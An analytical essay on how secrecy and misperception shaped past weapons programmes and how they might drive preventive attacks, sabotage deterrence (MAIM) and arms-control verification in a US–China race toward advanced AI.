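Foreign governments did not understand how advanced Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was until after the Gulf War of 1991, when United Nations inspectors uncovered and dismantled it. Iraq also destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons that year, some in secret and without proper records, which made it very hard to prove later that the weapons were gone.

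Saddam Hussein, Iraq's dictator, also had reasons to leave some doubt about his weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the final report of the American-led Iraq Survey Group, found that he wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions and then hoped to rebuild some of his weapons. His main worry was Iran, and he believed chemical weapons had saved him from it in the 1980s. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) adds that he stayed ambiguous to keep Iran uncertain. He needed the American government to believe that he had no such weapons and the Iranian government to suspect that he did, but each would hear whatever he told the other.

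American analysts did not believe Iraq's denials, because Iraq had lied before. They had also underestimated its nuclear programme before 1991 and did not want to repeat the mistake. They concentrated on the few things inspectors could not account for and paid too little attention to everything the inspectors had destroyed. A 2006 CIA review, published by the National Security Archive, faulted them for not considering how events looked to a paranoid dictatorship.

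Even Iraq's attempts to cooperate looked like deception. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, played the United Nations an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve agents. Powell took this as proof of a cover-up. According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon study concluded that he and American intelligence had misunderstood the conversation. The Iraqis had been trying to clear out what was left of the old programmes, as the inspectors wanted.

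The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam also misjudged American intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. A leader who expects his enemy to find out that he has no weapons sees less need to prove it.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no significant stocks of banned weapons. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group in its later stages, had expected to find more. When he presented the group's findings in 2004, he said Iraq's decision to admit inspectors had been a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles (PBS, 2004). By Time's count, 4,486 American and 318 allied troops died in the war, along with untold thousands of Iraqis.

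### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. In the following years the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research and make medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

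Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons but could not confirm it. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists found this explanation believable. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a factory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes biological weapons.

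The secret held until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western analysts had imagined. At first the American and British governments raised the matter only privately, and without threatening force, with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, whose reforms they did not want to endanger. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. American scientists who visited Sverdlovsk soon afterwards found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

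This history fits poorly with the theory that secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst and act on it. The Soviet programme was huge and illegal, and relations were probably calmer because the West did not know about it. But the weapons could not deter anyone who did not know about them, so the Soviet Union paid for a large arsenal that brought it little political benefit.

The United States publicly ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed this was a trick. The announcement did not reassure them because they had no way to check it, and because their own government was secretly running the kind of programme they suspected the Americans of keeping.

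### Did Japan's secrecy help to cause the Pacific War?

The historian Ben-Ami Shillony argues that military secrecy made war between Japan and the United States more likely. A government with little information about its rival tends to imagine the worst case and prepare for it. Intelligence services add to the problem because they would rather exaggerate a danger than miss one. Secrecy can help a state launch a surprise attack and win its first battles, but on Shillony's view, Japan might have been safer if it had shown more of its strength and plans.

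In a study of American intelligence between the world wars, Pyke (2016) finds that analysts judged Japan's industry and strategic position very accurately and correctly concluded that it could not win a long war. They were wrong about its technology and tactics, which contributed to the shock of the early defeats. They would have been less surprised if they had assumed the worst about Japanese aircraft and pilots.

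US leaders, too, saw the risk of war. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism* cites a December 1940 memorandum in which the secretaries of state, war and the navy recognised that Japan might seize Southeast Asia for its oil. They thought an attack on the Philippines was possible, but less likely than another course.

Secrecy may therefore have encouraged the war in a different way from the one Shillony describes. Because Japan hid how well it could fight, American leaders may have felt safer putting pressure on it, as Russia had before 1904. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, Japanese leaders knew their navy would grow weaker every month. This gave them a reason to attack soon, even though many doubted they could win a long war. More openness might have made the Americans more cautious, but it would not have relieved Japan's oil shortage.

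### What can these cases show about AI?

The historical record leaves out secret programmes that nobody ever discovered. It also leaves out most cases in which a state kept a secret and nothing happened, because historians write few books about uneventful cases. These six episodes therefore cannot show how often secrecy leads to war.

These six cases can show that some general claims are wrong. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that states don't always panic when a rival hides a programme from them, and the Cuban crisis, which followed the end of the missile gap, suggests that better information doesn't always calm them. Iraq was the only country in these cases to be attacked in peacetime to stop a suspected programme, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Americans and Soviets misjudged each other for decades without such an attack, which is mildly reassuring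 about the United States and China, though it is only one rivalry.

The length of the mistakes is less reassuring.

| Mistake | How long it lasted | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The Allies thought Germany might be close to a bomb | More than two years after Germany had set the idea aside | Captured papers |
| The United States thought a Soviet bomb was years away | About three years | Fallout from the first test |
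| The United States expected a large Soviet ICBM force | About four years | Satellites and a spy |
| The United States thought Iraq still had its banned weapons | About twelve years | An invasion |
| The West did not know the scale of the Soviet biological programme | More than fifteen years | A defector |

The political scientist Robert Jervis called intelligence a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job (cited in Stein, 2024). In these weapons programmes the finders eventually succeeded, but it took them years. In a fast take-off, the balance of power could change several times before anyone discovered a mistake that had lasted this long.

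Weapons used to change slowly enough for old information to stay useful. American analysts calculated in 1961 that even the simpler Soviet missile sites took about two years to build. If a satellite found nothing at a site, the Soviet Union could not have missiles ready there the next month. A picture of a data centre cannot rule out a major change in the software inside within a month.

Governments ran all the programmes in these cases, whereas private companies run the leading American AI projects, which makes outside signs harder to interpret. Flerov could infer a weapons project from missing articles because physicists normally published everything and had no commercial reason to stop. AI companies often withhold research to protect their profits, so a Chinese analyst could infer much less if they stopped publishing.

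AI also differs from earlier weapons programmes because a model can be copied. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to produce the plutonium and build its own. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen AI model almost immediately. A developer can also back up a model, so it could survive an attack like the one in which Israel destroyed Iraq's reactor.

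The Soviet biological programme is probably the closest of the six to a hidden AI project. Its laboratories had peaceful uses, its most important materials could fit in a small container, and outsiders could see the buildings without knowing what went on inside. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet the West didn't learn how large it was until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. An AI project that automated most of its research would have far fewer people who could defect and reveal its size.

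## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

Specialists doubt that the United States or China would bomb the other's AI laboratories, in large part because both have nuclear weapons. Iraq had none when Israel bombed its reactor or when the United States invaded. Specialists disagree more about covert sabotage, which some want governments to threaten openly.

### What would make an attack worthwhile?

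The main study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND Corporation researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They examined how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, leaving aside the technical questions about AGI. After working through three scenarios, they judged the chance of a preventive war to be low, and they kept this judgement in the final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

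Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, quotes in full. Applied to AGI, they look roughly like this:

| Variable | An attack is more tempting if | An attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AI improves itself, and the leader's army and economy put it to use within months | Adoption takes years and rivals have time to catch up |
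| How well an attack would work | The programme depends on a few large data centres | The programme is spread over many protected sites |
| What an attack would cost | The attacker expects to stay hidden or escape retaliation | The attack could lead to nuclear war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect a stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | Leaders think they could live with a stronger rival |

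An attack becomes likely only if leaders hold several beliefs at once. According to Burdette and Demelash, leaders might risk one if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and permanently, that this shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force could prevent it without starting a general war. If each belief had a 50% chance of taking hold, independently of the others, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

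The first two beliefs probably go together in practice, because a government that thinks AGI will be decisive has more reason to fear whoever gets it. The third belief is the hardest to hold about a country with hundreds of nuclear weapons, which is the main reason the risk is low.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack in order to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This reverses the usual story, in which the state that is behind panics. A state with AGI would know from experience what the technology could do, whereas a state without it would have to rely on guesses and reports. The state with AGI might also have better means of attack, and it would have a monopoly to lose.

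If the finding is right, a hidden lead could be dangerous to the follower as well as the leader. Suppose an American company secretly reached AGI and officials in Washington learned that a Chinese company was three months from the same point. China might not know about the American monopoly, and so would not know that Washington had a reason to attack. However, Washington would have only three months to agree on and plan an attack before the monopoly was due to end.

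### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let any state safely invade or dominate a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. If so, a state with such weapons could survive coming second in the race, and would have little reason to attack a rival to avoid it.

Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea, with about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, would then have been helpless without a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion even though the United States has thousands more. Fearon compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in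 which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

On this view, the economic growth that AGI might bring would not give the leading state military control over a nuclear-armed rival. To escape retaliation, the leading state would need to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence.

The first is difficult because so many separate things have to go right. Suppose that a rival has 100 or 300 weapons and that the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each:

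| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon, an attack on 300 weapons would have about one chance in four of leaving at least one. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker could not check whether its true chance per weapon was 99% or 99.99%. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine data from enough sensors to find every weapon, particularly if the defender uses decoys.

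The table would be misleading if a single cyberattack could disable every weapon at once, because the chances would no longer be independent. Fearon answers that states can disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly and protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and codes printed on paper. He adds that disrupting an enemy's communications would probably disarm it only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the effect wore off.

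A perfect defence would be harder still, because an attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or deliver bombs by other routes. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. A general can even choose the route of an attack by tossing a coin in private, and no intelligence could get the information needed to predict the result.

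Some critics think Fearon underestimates what a superintelligence might invent. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also object that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon responds to this kind of argument that if AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. He argues that racing for such powers would also be foolish, because nobody could trust their own government with them.

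This reply shows that unlimited imagination is useless for planning, but not that threats nobody has imagined are unlikely. Fearon's argument is strongest for the first years after AGI, when the leading state would still have to build sensors, missiles and submarines in factories and persuade thousands of people to use them in new ways. It is weaker for a superintelligence that has been improving itself for a decade.

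Fearon concedes that AGI could help a state seize territory that its rival does not consider vital, for instance by improving the targeting of ordinary missiles in a war over Taiwan. He also concedes that it could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the rival's countermeasures could create new dangers. He thinks a deliberate first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

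One of his points even suggests that AI could make leaders more cautious. A state that fears hackers in its systems cannot be sure that its weapons will work, so any complicated military operation looks riskier. This helps only if both sides share these doubts. If one side could find every intruder in its networks while disabling its enemy's, it might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

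Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* supports Fearon with an argument about conventional war. It argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy strategic victories because enemies adapt, and that AGI would face the same obstacles that make decisive victories between great powers so rare. Preventive attacks should therefore be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree with this analysis.

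### What if leaders believe that it can?

That condition is the weak point because leaders act on what they expect AGI to do, even if they are wrong, as Karl Mueller stresses in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

A government might not need to be very convinced. Take again the state that is 35% sure of a rival's secret programme and has a strike that works 70% of the time. The strike costs 20 and carries a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation worth 1,000, for an expected cost of 70. The programme threatens a loss of 100 if nuclear deterrence survives and 1,000 if AI neutralises it. If p is the probability that the state gives to the second outcome, it should strike if:

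0.35 × 0.7 × (100 + 900p) > 70

This holds once p is above about 21%, so the state could think that Fearon was probably right and still attack. But if it put the chance of retaliation at 20%, the expected cost would be 220, and p would have to be above 89%. The state's expectation of retaliation therefore matters at least as much as its scepticism about AI.

Mueller thinks a large war between great powers will remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see that it would be terrible. Smaller attacks are harder to prevent because they may be cheap and the attacker may hope that nobody will trace them. There is some level of harm below which a victim would never use nuclear weapons, but neither side knows in advance what that level is.

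A threat to respond in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race. If China destroyed part of a leading American project and the United States destroyed an equal part of a Chinese one, China might be pleased with the result. Mueller compares this to a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. To prevent such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something worse than an equal loss, and China might doubt that it would follow through.

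Leaders in Beijing can find plenty of evidence for the view that AGI will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government has less influence over this than AI companies, which can attract investors by promising spectacular results.

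Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them to prepare but may also make them more willing to attack. Clark thinks the case for keeping them informed is less obvious than it first looks.

Keeping governments ignorant would be a fragile form of safety. A government that had dismissed AGI as hype might learn the truth suddenly, from a spy or a crisis, and have days instead of years to think about it. It would also have done little about other dangers, such as losing control of AI. Fearon's chapter suggests it would be better to discuss in detail what AI could do, while also explaining why a nuclear-armed state that fell behind could still defend itself.

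Uncertainty can strengthen the case for preventive action or discourage it, according to a RAND paper on geopolitical risk, which Argentina's national defence university summarises in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*. A leader who cannot rule out disaster may want to act early, but one who cannot tell whether an attack is necessary or would work may prefer to wait.

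Chinese leaders may not believe that the United States will build a superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to one. Sceptical leaders would see less need to attack, but if they turned out to be wrong, they might change their minds at the most dangerous moment.

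Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that economies and armies would need more than a few years to adopt it widely. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If AGI arrives before the 2030s but adoption takes as long as Mueller assumed, a rival will still have several years to respond without force. But the rival would have to believe it had that time, despite reports that AI research was running at several times its old speed.

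### An explosion that a rival can see

Rendall and colleagues share many of these doubts about preventive war. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Data centres are easier to destroy, but bombing them would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. They find it hard to imagine either the United States or China doing this in ordinary circumstances.

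They think a state could become more willing to attack if its rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a precedent, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept what it saw as a dangerous shift in power.

In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and could demand their removal. He chose a naval blockade instead of an air strike, and the two sides made a deal. The comparison is limited because a government that discovered a rival's intelligence explosion would find it harder to say what it wanted removed, or to check that it had gone. That would make a peaceful settlement harder to reach, but it would also make it harder to know what to bomb.

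An explosion visible to everyone would leave less time for doubt and diplomacy. In the earlier example of accelerating software progress, the first two doublings took ten and a half months and the next two took under six. A government that waited for the first two doublings to be convinced would have about half as long to respond before software efficiency quadrupled again. If it needed six months to agree on a policy and prepare an operation, it might conclude that it had to begin before the evidence was clear.

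The evidence might come from the leader itself. Anthropic, for example, published figures in which the share of lightly supervised AI research rose from 1% to 26% in five months. A Chinese official could read them as the start of an intelligence explosion or as one company's measure of routine tasks. The figures gave outsiders some warning, but no way to tell whether the share would reach 35% or 90% in the next five months.

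War could also start over Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of conflict between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or pressure it, even if AI had not caused the fighting. A government that would never bomb a rival's data centre in peacetime might be willing to do so once the two were at war.

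### Exercises and mathematical games

Researchers can watch how informed people behave in an invented crisis, though they can't test these arguments on real governments. RAND has run a series of "Day After AGI" exercises for this purpose. Participants face both an acute crisis for American security and a sign of where AI is heading. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and asks the group what the events mean and what the United States should do.

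*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes several runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants' willingness to risk stability in a crisis depended on how much they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. They had read the same scenario but chose differently because they expected different things from the technology, which fits Mueller's argument and the RAND study of preventive attack.

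The exercise is more useful for showing how such decisions are made than for estimating the risk of war. Seminar participants do not risk losing cities, so they may be bolder or more cautious than officials who do. The group was also advising Washington, so the results provide little evidence of how leaders in Beijing would behave.

Mathematical games leave out personality and politics but make the incentives clear. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome when the United States and China play the game only once.

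For example, suppose each country cares only about its position relative to the other. An attacker loses 1 by carrying out sabotage, which shifts the balance by 4 in its favour.

| | The other country holds back | The other country sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −4 |
| Sabotage | 3 | −1 |

Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and get a payoff of −1 each, although each would get 0 if neither did.

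Repeated play can prevent this, because a country has a reason to behave if it expects to be punished later for misbehaving. A fast take-off weakens that protection, because if one side might soon be too strong to punish, the game becomes more like one played only once. Root also extends the model to include dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These could create the conditions for cooperation, at least on keeping the technology from spreading.

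Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument against racing. An American official who wants to race presumably thinks that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, China has a strong reason to stop an American project by force. The official cannot rely on these assumptions to justify racing and then ignore them when estimating the risk of war. The argument does not apply to someone who wants to race for economic reasons and expects no decisive advantage.

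Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too, and attacks only because it fears the other will not. In the table above, by contrast, a country gains by sabotaging even if it is certain the other will hold back. If the trust dilemma is the better description, restraint could do more good than the table suggests.

### How would deterrence by sabotage work?

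*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state should not make an aggressive bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage any such attempt.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a dangerous project before it is finished. A state that relies on MAIM therefore has to recognise a bid for dominance while it is still research, whereas the victim of a nuclear attack knows that it has happened.

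A state would begin with espionage to learn how far its rival had got. It could then sabotage the project covertly, turn to open cyberattacks if that failed, and finally strike the data centres. The earlier steps are meant to make the later ones unnecessary, since a state that can slow a project quietly does not have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, and that the leading powers are therefore already in this position, whether or not they have announced it. On this view, governments can only make the situation more or less stable. They can, for example, agree on what would trigger a response and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

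Deterring a rival by threatening to attack its AI programme depends on seeing the rival's progress. If a state cannot tell when its rival is making a bid for dominance, it will make the threat too late or against the wrong project.

### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Jason Ross Arnold's 2025 article "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" centres its criticism of deterrence on the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress. A state watching for a dangerous AI project can sabotage a harmless one or miss a dangerous one. If it acts on weaker evidence, it misses fewer dangerous projects but sabotages more harmless ones.

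Suppose a state reviews its intelligence every month and there is a 1% chance each month that the rival begins a real bid for dominance. It can use a sensitive alarm or a cautious one:

| | Sensitive alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a real bid in a month | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a false alarm in a month | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in two years | 71% | 11% |
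| Chance that the first month's alarm is genuine | 14% | 45% |

A state that acts on the first warning from either alarm is more likely to attack a harmless project than a dangerous one. Real bids are rare, so most warnings are false even if the alarm is fairly good.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. A leader has less reason to hold back if it expects to suffer sabotage anyway. Suppose that a successful bid is worth 100 to the leader and that sabotage costs it 50. Holding back is then the better choice if:

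chance of detecting a bid > 2/3 + 1/3 × chance of a false alarm

If there were no false alarms, the rival would have to detect 67% of bids. Over two years, it would have to detect about 70% with the cautious alarm and about 90% with the sensitive one.

Whether it could do so depends on how long a bid takes. If each month brings an independent chance of detection, the sensitive alarm detects 80% of bids that last one month and 96% of those that last two. The cautious alarm does not pass 70% until the third month, when it reaches 78%. Both alarms would therefore deter a project that needed six months, but neither would deter one that needed only a month. MAIM works worst in a fast take-off, which is also when a rival would be most anxious to use it.

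These figures are invented, and real warnings would not be independent. Three reports that rely on the same badly placed spy are worth little more than one. But the example shows why better detection matters more to MAIM than better means of sabotage. A state that was good at sabotage but poor at detection would be dangerous and would do little to deter its rivals.

### What counts as a bid for dominance?

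Even a state with perfect intelligence would have to decide which developments in a rival's AI programme called for a response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, argues in "Refining MAIM" (2025) that the proposal leaves its red lines unclear. The leading state can cross a red line by accident if it does not know where it is, and a rival that has not decided where to draw one may hesitate until it is too late.

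The start of an intelligence explosion would be the most natural red line for an attack, but it is a gradual process. There is no specific share of AI research done with little human supervision at which ordinary automation becomes a bid to dominate the world. A company could also change the share it reports by changing how it counts.

A line based on hardware, such as a limit on the size of data centres, would be easier to check. But it would miss improvements in software and would cover large sites that only served customers. An early line gives the rival more time to act but requires the leading state to give up more. An American government might agree not to let AI run a whole laboratory unsupervised. It would be much less likely to agree to stop building data centres, and it would not believe a rival that threatened war over them.

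Mueller's chapter on deterrence partly defends vague lines. If a line is precise, an opponent knows how far it can safely go and may go right up to that limit. A vaguer threat may keep the opponent further away. Leaders also dislike exact commitments because they want to keep their options open.

A vague red line is more useful when events move slowly. During the Cold War, each superpower could test the other's limits over years and learn from the reaction. An AI company whose research had just doubled in speed could cross such a line between two diplomatic meetings, without its own government noticing.

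### Would the threat be credible, and would sabotage be enough?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that either country would carry out the threat. The United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites, and neither could hit all the sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks that intelligence about AI progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack.

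The distribution of computing power supports the first point. The United States has about seven times as much as China, and would still have more than three times as much if China destroyed half of the American share. An American attack would be easier because China has fewer large sites, but China could respond with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage short of bombing is more believable because the attacker risks less. But in a 2025 post, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work", Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that such sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can repair their systems, restore backups and start again.

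Repeated sabotage could add up to a longer delay, but the victim would learn from each attempt. Suppose the first operation sets a project back six months and each later one achieves half as much as the one before. The delays are then 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total stays below 12 months however many attempts follow. If the leader made no progress in that time, a rival nine months behind could catch up, but one two years behind could not.

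A delay may still be worthwhile, because it could give the two governments time to negotiate or let the attacker steal or copy the leader's methods. But it would not stop the leader permanently, so an attacker that expected to end up at the leader's mercy would have to keep attacking or escalate to something more violent. The early levels of MAIM are supposed to make strikes unnecessary, but if they only delay the leader, the attacker may instead learn that nothing milder than a strike will work.

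The victim's response also matters. Covert sabotage can look like an ordinary fault. If the victim does not realise it was attacked, it will not retaliate, but it may not be deterred either. If it does identify the attacker, it may treat the attack as the start of a wider conflict.

### What does the defence of MAIM answer?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer their critics in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025). They argue that states can learn a good deal about AI projects by spying on the companies, and that a threat can deter even if its limits are somewhat vague.

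The point about spying is fair, since states need not rely on satellites alone. IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, and doubts that American companies have the security to prevent it. A spy who could read a laboratory's internal messages would know far more about an intelligence explosion than an analyst counting cooling towers in satellite images. Such access would reduce both false alarms and missed breakthroughs, which adjusting the alarm in the earlier example could not do.

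But this makes MAIM depend on the leader's poor security. American companies and officials are trying to improve that security, largely to stop China from stealing models. If they succeed, China will no longer know enough about American progress to judge when to attack, though it will still be able to photograph and attack the data centres. As AI takes over research, fewer people may also know enough to be useful to a spy.

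The reply convincingly answers the demand for precisely defined red lines, since nuclear powers have managed for decades without publishing exactly what would make them fire. It is less convincing about the speed of events, because those powers had time to learn each other's limits.

Neither argument deals with the problem of delay. A leading state that expects repeated sabotage may prefer to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja could argue, but one that expects to finish within a few months might instead work faster and hide its work better.

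Their title makes a more modest claim than the one their critics sometimes attack. Deterrence could be unreliable and still be better than an unrestrained race. But if the two countries could reassure each other in some other way, an arrangement that tempts each of them to attack on weak evidence would be a poor choice.

Some dispute that nuclear weapons already provide enough restraint. A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that leaders who see AGI as a contest with a single winner will regard losing their sovereignty as worse than risking war, so the threat of mutual destruction will no longer deter them. Fearon denies that the contest has a single winner, but his argument offers less protection if leaders believe it does, because they would make the same calculation even if they were wrong.

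### Should data centres be easy or hard to attack?

MAIM works only if each side's AI projects remain vulnerable. This conflicts with the RAND study of preventive attack, which recommends spreading data centres out, protecting them and building spare capacity so that an attacker would have less to gain.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the second approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster however the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

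Resilience has a clear advantage if the main danger is a mistaken attack. It works even if the attacker's intelligence is wrong, and it doesn't depend on states agreeing on a red line. Protecting a data centre also threatens a rival less than building missiles does. But a programme that nobody can stop may look more frightening. If China thought that American data centres would soon be too well protected to attack, it might see a reason to attack before the protection was finished.

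Which danger is greater depends on how decisive AGI would be. If China's nuclear weapons would still protect it, as Fearon argues, it could tolerate a resilient American programme. If they would not, that resilience would remove China's last means of stopping the United States short of nuclear war. Mueller notes that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack and also leave it exposed to reassure a rival.

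Governments do not entirely control how well data centres are protected from attack. Private companies own most of the American industry, and they choose where to build mainly based on the price of land and electricity. Mueller expects them to resist expensive protection unless someone persuades them that they need it. They may also spread their data centres across several sites because no single place has enough power, which would make the data centres harder to destroy even though that was not the purpose.

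## Can rivals reassure each other without giving up their secrets?

A state could reassure a rival by admitting its inspectors, but the inspectors might learn things that would help the rival copy or attack what they had come to check. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state much easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

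Suppose that cheating gains a state 60 if inspectors miss it and costs the state 40 if they find it. Inspectors must then have at least a 60% chance of finding it to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to the state, and that inspectors who could find everything would expose secrets worth 40. If exposure grows in step with the chance of detection, the state will accept a chance of up to 75%, so any level between 60% and 75% would work. But if complete inspection would expose secrets worth 80, the state will accept no more than 37.5%, and no agreement is possible. In general, an agreement requires:

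gain from cheating ÷ (gain from cheating + penalty) ≤ value of the agreement ÷ value of the secrets that complete inspection would expose

A fast take-off would make this condition harder to meet, because a few months of undetected cheating could bring a much larger lead. If the gain from cheating rose from 60 to 160, inspectors would need an 80% chance of detecting it. The state would reject inspections that thorough even if its secrets were worth only 40.

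### Why is AI so hard to monitor?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are often identical and closely bound together. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses, so an inspector can check a uranium enrichment plant without learning much about the country's banks or car factories. But the same AI model could help an insurance company write software and help an air force plan a raid. To confirm that nobody was using the model to plan a raid, inspectors might have to examine the secrets of both the company and the air force.

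Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would keep military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Its members would enforce common standards, such as watermarks that others can verify, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. If armed forces had to run their AI on a distinct kind of chip, for example, inspectors could check a commercial data centre for those chips without examining its models or its customers' data.

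Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might pay more for systems that met the standards, shut other suppliers out of valuable markets and help pay for compliance. This makes the cartel more plausible than a treaty covering all AI, which would need the consent of many more governments and much more intrusive inspection.

The cartel's main weakness is that its labels show only what a system is for, while a rival also fears what else the system could do. A government in a crisis could put a civilian model to military use within hours. The jump a rival fears most might not involve a military system, since a company could use AI to improve AI while selling the results to office workers. The labels could help Chinese officials recognise an American system for controlling drones, but not judge how far ahead an American company's internal models were.

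### What could each side show cheaply?

States could disclose some facts about their AI without opening their laboratories.

| What the leader shows | What a rival learns | What the leader gives away |
|---|---|---|
| How many AI chips it has and where | The greatest possible size of its automated research workforce | A list of targets |
| The share of chips used for research | Whether companies are moving chips from customers to research | Business plans |
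| Test scores of its best internal models | Roughly how far ahead it is | Which results are achievable |
| Prompt warnings of accidents | That an intrusion was not an attack | What its systems can do, and perhaps a flaw that nobody has repaired |

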